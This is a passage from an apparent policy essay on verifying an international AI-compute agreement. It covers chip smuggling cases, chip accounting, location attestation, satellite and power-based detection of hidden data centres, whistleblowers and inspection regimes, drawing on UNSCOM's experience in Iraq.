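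The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave about 530,000 chips and the second about 700,000. The results are fairly close, but both depend on press investigations, and some of the same chips probably appear in both.

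In the largest case, American prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026 with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with the buyer's premises could have seen the problem, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's growth medium. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, but alleges that most of the servers went there.

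Other buyers were just as unlikely. Grunewald describes financing documents that trace banned Nvidia servers in China to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. They indicate that an online liquor retailer's subsidiary sold the servers to a company that distributes drones, and that this company now rents them to Moonshot. The developer disputes the documents. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that Chinese owners control at least two of Nvidia's customers in California, where a sale would not appear in export records.

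Small purchases are harder to spot. *Covert Compute* (2026), a study by the American research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into much larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments, worth a total of $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS is almost certain that this understates the trade. If Epoch AI is even roughly right, public documents show only a tiny part of it.

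In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, because two customs services can list different countries for goods that pass through a third port, but smuggling is still a good explanation for a gap of that size.

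Inspectors under an agreement should not count on finding evidence like this. China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so dealers there advertise them online, and Chinese customs officers had little reason to leave them out of the statistics. If China had promised to limit its chips and meant to cheat, it would have good reason to close the dealers' websites and take the chips out of the statistics.

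### The 50,000 chips at Megaspeed

A chip balance has already been tried on a real company, Singapore-based Megaspeed, which rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as the chips stayed outside China and neither their owner nor its parent company was Chinese. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request, it found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000, or 37 per cent, missing.

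Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but has not said how many it found there. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling anything.

The missing chips make up 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list, or about two fifths. If Nvidia did find them, the list's total falls by that much, and Epoch AI's model makes some allowance for this possibility. Simply counting them as smuggled repeats the mistake analysts made with Iraq's missing missiles. But Nvidia sold the chips and has an interest in the result, so an inspector could not accept its word without the serial numbers.

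Megaspeed's records showed warning signs from the start. McGuire points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the company became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean company. Three weeks before that transfer, Washington had blocked sales to companies with headquarters in China. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars of chips. Nvidia put it on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

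### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location attestation, a way for a chip to prove where it is, would fill some of the gaps that resale leaves in the records. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

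Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a signal, the signal covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The method works less well near a border, because even a fairly small circle around Hanoi would include part of China.

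If somebody extracts a chip's key, a computer in Singapore can use it to sign for the chip and answer in time, even though the chip is in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart call key extraction the main security problem and think chips will probably need better protection against tampering. If every chip has a different key, a cheat would have to break into each one, which would be slow for 100,000 chips. If the manufacturer kept copies of the keys, stealing those would be much quicker.

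A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot reply to a location check. Location attestation would therefore give inspectors a list of chips that had not replied, some broken, some in storage and perhaps some hidden. An agreement would need to require owners to show these chips to inspectors within a fixed time, so inspectors would still have to visit sites.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, which customers can use to prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use it. This is a useful but small trial, since Broadcom ships about eight times as many TPUs in a single quarter.

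### The Senate hearing and American law

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. After denying for years that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, he conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips, and that Nvidia could not control how chips moved through the supply chain (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). In his written statement, he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

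He had reasons to play down what Nvidia could have known. McGuire's criticism matters more for a chip balance: senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and Huang could not or would not say. McGuire wants investigators to use the records of Nvidia and all its customers to work out how many chips went to each data centre. By the time of the hearing, nobody had done this even for one suspicious buyer.

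In early December 2026, American law did not yet require location verification for chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version of it in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department could choose signal-based location checks or only periodic audits. In mid-November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

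Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a cheater could move the chips beforehand. The objection is sound, because Iraq needed only a day's notice to move magnets that filled a tank transporter, and servers are much easier to move.

The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia had earlier objected to "kill switches and backdoors" in its chips. However,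 a chip can report its location without allowing anyone to shut it down remotely.

The government has also tightened the rules on sales. McGuire writes that since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that China may no longer rent large numbers of chips that it could not buy. Licences create records, but these are useful only if officials check them. Mills (2026) reports in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that the Commerce Department approved sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared to be empty.

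All these measures apply to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. China would be very unlikely to accept an agreement that required location verification only for exported chips, so chips in American data centres would need it too.

### Where Iraq is a poor guide

Inspectors would also have to trace chips sold before an agreement. UNSCOM faced a similar task with Iraq's past purchases, but those included only a few hundred missiles, whereas companies would have sold many millions of chips. Sales records would often identify only the first buyer, and older chips may lack a secure way to prove their location. These chips would matter less as total computing capacity grew. If capacity kept multiplying by 3.3 a year, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would provide 30 per cent of the total a year later and 9 per cent after two years. Growth may already be slowing,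 since You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly sales have grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An agreement that stopped the growth would also stop the older chips' share from shrinking. Governments that might want such an agreement later would therefore benefit from registering new chips now.

UNSCOM did best with the missiles Iraq had imported and worst with the engines it built itself, because no foreign supplier had records of those engines to check against Iraq's. A government that meant to cheat on AI chips could likewise tell its own factories what to record. China is moving from imports to its own production. According to Mills, Chinese companies had 41 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55 per cent from about 95 per cent in 2022.

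Inspectors could still estimate those factories' maximum output, as they did with the Iraqi workshops that built calutron parts. Chinese chipmakers depend on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML sells them some of the most important ones. ASML's sales records would help inspectors estimate an upper limit on Chinese production. The MATCH Act, a bill that McGuire expects Congress to pass, would ban exports of ASML's deep-ultraviolet immersion machines to China. That would slow China down, but if China learned to build its own machines, inspectors would lose the foreign records too.

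*Makers inside the inspected state.* The United States could press Nvidia, Google and Broadcom to falsify their sales records, and an agreement that bound the United States would need to allow for this. Iraq had no such power over a British company selling growth medium. Google's figures would be especially hard to check, because it designs chips for its own data centres and there may be no independent buyer to ask. In Kay's experience, companies talked to inspectors when their governments told them to, and a government that was hiding chips would tell them not to. The best check on American figures would be the records of TSMC in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea, but China might not trust those either, since both places rely on American protection.

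## Finding undeclared AI chips on the ground

If a chip balance left 100,000 chips unaccounted for, inspectors would have to search buildings for them. A running AI chip draws a lot of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, and inspectors can look for both from outside. Swipe sampling, which can detect a single particle of enriched uranium, would not help, because AI chips are mostly silicon and metal, like the chips in a telephone, and leave no distinctive isotope behind.

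A chip in storage draws no power and gives off no heat, so no satellite or meter will find it, but it also does no computing. To use a large hidden stock, a government would need a building with enough power and cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. Inspectors who had missed the chips might still notice the construction, unless a suitable building already existed.

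### A hundred thousand chips in megawatts

Figures for two American data centres and one equipment specification give a rough conversion from chips to power. The Federation's study covers Colossus, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Colossus's larger successor, Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* gives the power draw of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

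| | Chips | Power | Power per 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | 200,000 | about 300 MW | 150 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 770,000 | nearly 1,000 MW | 130 MW |
| One Blackwell rack | 72 | up to 0.12 MW | 167 MW, before cooling |

The missing chips would need about 130 megawatts, roughly as much power as Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya, whose electricity supply helped expose it. In a country with a large computing industry, such a load could have many innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the hidden site would add less than half of one per cent to the total.

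Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 119 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or 44 megawatts per 100,000. If that is right, within two years someone hiding chips could get the same computing power from little more than a third of the electricity.

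### Seeing a data centre from above

Analysts recognise a large AI data centre by the cooling equipment with rows of fans, backup generators and electrical substation outside the main building. Warehouses and factories may have one or two of these, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on the combination. It describes a search that began with a newspaper report of Amazon data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers scanned satellite pictures of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. In 1991 a photo interpreter similarly recognised Iraq's calutron discs from having seen such discs elsewhere.

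Cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of a data centre's size. At one building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies almost the same capacity. Epoch AI's estimates were almost exactly right in both cases where it could learn the true cooling capacity. Its estimates of the computing equipment's power use are less certain, and it expects 80 per cent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

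They can do this in China too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest site that satellites can find at around 10 megawatts, far below what 100,000 chips need. It cites a test in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful, and thinks even very large data centres may look too ordinary for analysts to find without a lead.

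Both can be right, because recognising a data centre in a chosen picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. As an invented example, suppose software wrongly flags one building in a thousand, and the country has a million large buildings. The software would flag about a thousand wrong buildings along with the hidden site, and inspectors would need other information to identify the right one.

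Epoch AI's catalogue, compiled from public sources, covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Companies had announced many of the sites it lists, and it concentrates on large ones in the United States. Intelligence agencies could find more, but they would be looking for sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that they studied concealment only lightly, so their conclusion rests on judgment rather than measurement.

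Satellites are better at checking a site that inspectors already know about. In April 2025 the developer of a planned 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Satellite pictures from that month show unfinished foundations, and in August the steel still looked incomplete. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", or the announcement may have been advertising, but an inspector with free or cheap pictures could have seen that the building did not match it.

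### Exhaust, heat and electricity records

The nearest thing to environmental sampling so far is a study of Colossus 2, which gets its electricity from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometres away. Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, so Gauld and colleagues measured nitrogen dioxide with a NASA satellite instrument that covers most of North America every hour. Single images were too noisy, so they rotated each one to line up the wind directions and averaged two weeks at a time. The exhaust plume first appeared in December 2025. After February 2026 the plant gave off about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, roughly 19 times what they expected from its permit.

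The method worked because the emissions were so high. Gauld and colleagues could not have detected the plant at the expected 47 kilograms an hour. Nitrogen dioxide is also only evidence that somebody is burning fuel. Inspectors can learn much more from a trace of 90 per cent enriched uranium, which has very few innocent explanations.

Heat has the same weakness. SatVu (2025), a British company, published a thermal picture from space of a large bitcoin mine operating in Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Scher and Thiergart think that thermal pictures may show whether a data centre is running, since its temperature changes little through the day, but that satellites probably cannot tell an AI data centre from any other.

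Electricity records could narrow the search. Most buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high around the clock. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, so a hall with 100,000 AI chips would not stand out by its demand alone. Inspectors could still take the list of large, steady customers, cross off the declared data centres and the factories they could identify, and visit the rest.

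Inspectors would need electricity records that had not been falsified to find a hidden data centre by its power use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. But a government hiding a data centre would have more reason to alter one customer's bill than national statistics, and in many countries the government owns the power company.

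### Arriving without notice

AI chips are much easier to move than Iraq's magnets were, but moving large numbers of them is still slow. Nvidia describes its current Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 chips, as modular and cable-free. A hundred thousand chips would fill about 1,400 of these racks. If workers could disconnect and load ten racks an hour, a rate invented for illustration, they would need almost six days to remove them all. With a day's notice, they could remove about 17,000 chips.

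If the chips were removed, the building would remain. Inspectors could estimate how many chips it could have held from its cooling equipment, power supply and floor plan, as they estimated the number of calutrons from the stripped halls at Tarmiya. They could not be sure that the chips had ever arrived, because an emptied data centre looks much like one awaiting its first delivery.

Data disappears far more quickly. An operator can stop a training run or destroy the key to an encrypted disk in the time it takes inspectors to get through the gate, so even if they arrive without warning, they might find the chips idle. It would make sense to start with whatever takes longest to change. Inspectors could photograph the hall, count the racks, and compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration. They could also ask the power company for the previous weeks' meter readings, which the operator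 cannot alter by switching the chips off.

If the agreement only required governments to declare their chips, inspectors could check compliance from the serial numbers alone. An undeclared chip would be a violation whether it was used to design medicines or weapons. An agreement that restricted how chips were used would be much harder to check on a visit. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could judge a data centre's size, but would probably need chips that record their own activity to find an unauthorised training run.

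Inspectors could also leave a power meter at a declared site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a meter outside the chips could catch an operator who claims to be running finished models for customers but is secretly training a new one. In the usual kind of training, thousands of chips do one step of the calculation together, exchange their results and start the next step, so their power use rises and falls with each step. The detector searches the readings for this rhythm, even if its pace drifts, and it still worked against many attempts to disguise the training. The statistical test can run continuously without the risk of false alarms growing over time. It caught most of the hidden runs within a day, which is early in a large training run that lasts for months. However, the meter only covers the site where it is installed, so it would push a determined cheat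 towards hidden sites.

### Electronic records

A secret data centre would need purchase orders, power contracts, payrolls and logs of computing jobs, the modern equivalents of the files that Kay's team carried out of Baghdad. Other organisations would hold copies of some of these. A site drawing 130 megawatts needs an agreement with a power company or its own power station, and usually permits. Epoch AI often learns the number and size of a data centre's backup generators from air-quality permits. In Memphis, the power company published a satellite picture marked with the capacity of Colossus's substations.

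A permit can also expose a violation. The local authorities had allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial pictures taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 in early 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI began removing the extra turbines after complaints from the public. The site was already well known, and it was in a country where permits are public and private groups can take such pictures. Inspectors looking for a secret military data centre could not count on these conditions.

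Job logs would allow another kind of material balance. A hundred thousand chips provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the logs account for only 2 million, the remaining 400,000 may have been idle time or undeclared work, and power readings could help tell which. Baker and colleagues propose this sort of accounting for known data centres. They also propose rerunning part of the declared work on computers both sides trust, to see whether it gives the declared result.

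Logs are easy to falsify, since an operator can change a file without leaving a trace. To make changes detectable, each entry can carry a short mathematical fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes all the later fingerprints, and an inspector who has kept yesterday's fingerprint will see that it no longer matches. The fingerprints cannot reveal a job that the operator never recorded, so inspectors would still need the meter.

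Encryption is a bigger obstacle. Gallucci could recognise a bomb diagram without knowing Arabic, but no inspector can read a well-encrypted disk without the key. The operator could also have a legitimate reason to withhold the key, because the same disk might hold a model that cost billions of dollars to develop, and anyone who could read it could copy it. That is a stronger reason than the one Iraq gave in 1991, when it claimed the papers were only personnel files.

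*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses how 24 of the IAEA's tools might work for AI. Krawec sees little prospect of full hardware inventories, the counterpart of the agency's lists of nuclear material, because no organisation has the authority to demand them. She is more optimistic about a shared database of public information, which researchers could build without permission. The IAEA updates its own nuclear database twice a day, and its analysts check the entries for the countries assigned to them. A similar database for AI would help inspectors choose questions, but its biggest gaps would be on the governments they most needed to question.

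### Staff who might talk

Construction workers, electricians, technicians and researchers would all know something about a large hidden data centre. Suppose that each person who understands what it is has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is then 87 per cent with 200 such people and 18 per cent with 20. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and people who work together do not decide independently, but the example shows how much the chance of a report depends on the number of people who know.

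Wasil and colleagues recommend offering whistleblowers anonymous reporting channels, legal protection and financial rewards. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch helped to bring about a $415 million settlement in 2016, and later shared $83 million, a fifth of the settlement. AI staff earn so much that rewards might need to be about this large to persuade them to come forward.

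Money and job protection help somebody who reports an employer to a government, but they are much less useful when the government runs the hidden site. Hussein Kamel could reveal what he knew only after he had left Iraq, and he was killed after he went back. An agreement would therefore have to offer informants and their families a safe place to live abroad, which a government may see as an invitation to defect.

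*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that there is reason to hope for whistleblowers, since governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were widespread, and some insiders would then share that fear. This is plausible for an ordinary company, but a government staffing a secret project would look for people who did not share the fear, or who thought a rival's AI was the greater danger.

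Insiders may also have no safe way to reach an inspector. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews, so that staff can talk without having to approach an inspector themselves. If inspectors interview everyone, a private conversation does not single anyone out. The draft treaty gives international interviews a smaller role, as spot checks on what governments report about their own researchers. Interviews in Iraq became much less useful once officials began to sit in on them. An agreement could forbid that from the start.

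Inspectors would also need enough expertise to understand the answers they get. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, reports that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. UNSCOM borrowed experts from governments when it could not afford or find them elsewhere, and some also served their governments' interests. An AI inspectorate could easily end up in the same position, with most qualified people working for the companies it inspects.

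### Inspections by consent

All this works only if inspectors can get in. Iraq had little choice after losing a war, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI chips, are nuclear powers with vetoes in the Security Council. They would accept inspectors only under an agreement they both helped write, and either could withdraw from it.

Rivals have agreed to intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Each side accepted this because it could inspect the other in return, a right Iraq was never offered.

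The Uppsala analysis compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used inspectors from an international organisation in 5 per cent. Treaties among many countries used such inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. International organisations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new AI inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

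These percentages show what governments have agreed to, not which arrangement catches more cheats. An agreement between the United States and China alone would resemble the inspections at Votkinsk more than a worldwide inspectorate.

The legal power closest to UNSCOM's is the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes this as a precedent for international search warrants covering buildings, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each warrant. This would protect the host from searches made without specific grounds for suspicion, but more people would know the target in advance. The larger problem is that no government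 has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that formal challenges go unused when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron, because no government wants to make the accusation. No challenge inspections have taken place, so nobody can test whether patronage is the decisive reason. Governments may also fear embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, or retaliation against their own sites. But the patronage explanation fits Iraq, where inspectors lost their leverage as the Security Council's permanent members divided. It also suggests that governments would be reluctant to issue challenges over AI chips, since the main suspects would be great powers themselves.

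They propose making some inspections automatic. If monitoring data crossed an agreed threshold, for example by showing a large unexplained electrical load, inspectors would visit without anyone having to make an accusation. This would make inspections easier to start, but the host could still keep inspectors out. It would then be breaking a rule it had accepted in advance instead of rejecting a rival's accusation. Someone would also have to choose the threshold, and every false alarm would give the host a reason to ask for a higher one.

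### Three inspections or seven

Governments have argued over such lines before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks in early 1963 on banning nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

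Neither number came from seismology. Suppose there were twenty suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would find it 15 per cent of the time with three visits and 35 per cent with seven. Scientists could calculate those odds, and better instruments could improve them by shortening the list of tremors. Politicians had to decide whether 15 or 35 per cent was enough to deter cheating and worth the risk of letting in spies.

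Daley expects the same dispute over AI and thinks it could reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may not end this cycle, because software that can detect a forbidden training run from power readings may also reveal how fast a rival's laboratory is progressing.

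The risk he describes can't yet be tested because no AI agreement exists. But the spying he describes has happened once before, when the United States used UNSCOM's cameras to intercept Iraqi military communications. Any government negotiating an AI agreement will remember that.

### Secrets and lawful uses

The same AI data centre can do both medical research and military planning. Iraq's fermenters and growth medium are a better comparison than its nerve agents, because they also had civilian uses, while sarin has none. Inspectors took four years to establish what Al Hakam was for, and relied on evidence of a large unexplained purchase of growth medium. Agreements that only require governments to declare their chips mostly avoid the need to determine what a site is for, which is a strong argument for starting with them.

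Secrecy would still be a problem, because a visit to count chips could show a rival how much computing power the army has and how a company connects its machines. Arms controllers deal with this through managed access, in which the host may cover equipment or limit where inspectors go as long as the inspectors can still answer the agreed question. For a chip count, the host could switch off the screens and let inspectors read only the serial numbers. Iraq obtained something similar for its "sensitive" sites in 1996 and applied the term to most of the places UNSCOM wanted to search, so an agreement would need to define "sensitive" narrowly and set a short deadline for admitting inspectors.

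Daley would go further and let the inspected side check exactly what information the monitoring equipment had collected and passed on. Researchers have tested ways of limiting leaks in six narrow tasks, but he concedes that nobody knows whether they would work against a government's intelligence service.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on computing in known data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. The plan involves installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could check sensitive records without showing them to either side. Their judgement rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in AI methods and military use of the chips. However, the monitoring hardware would not find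 an undeclared data centre, and they expect satellites and intelligence to show only in broad terms what another state is doing.
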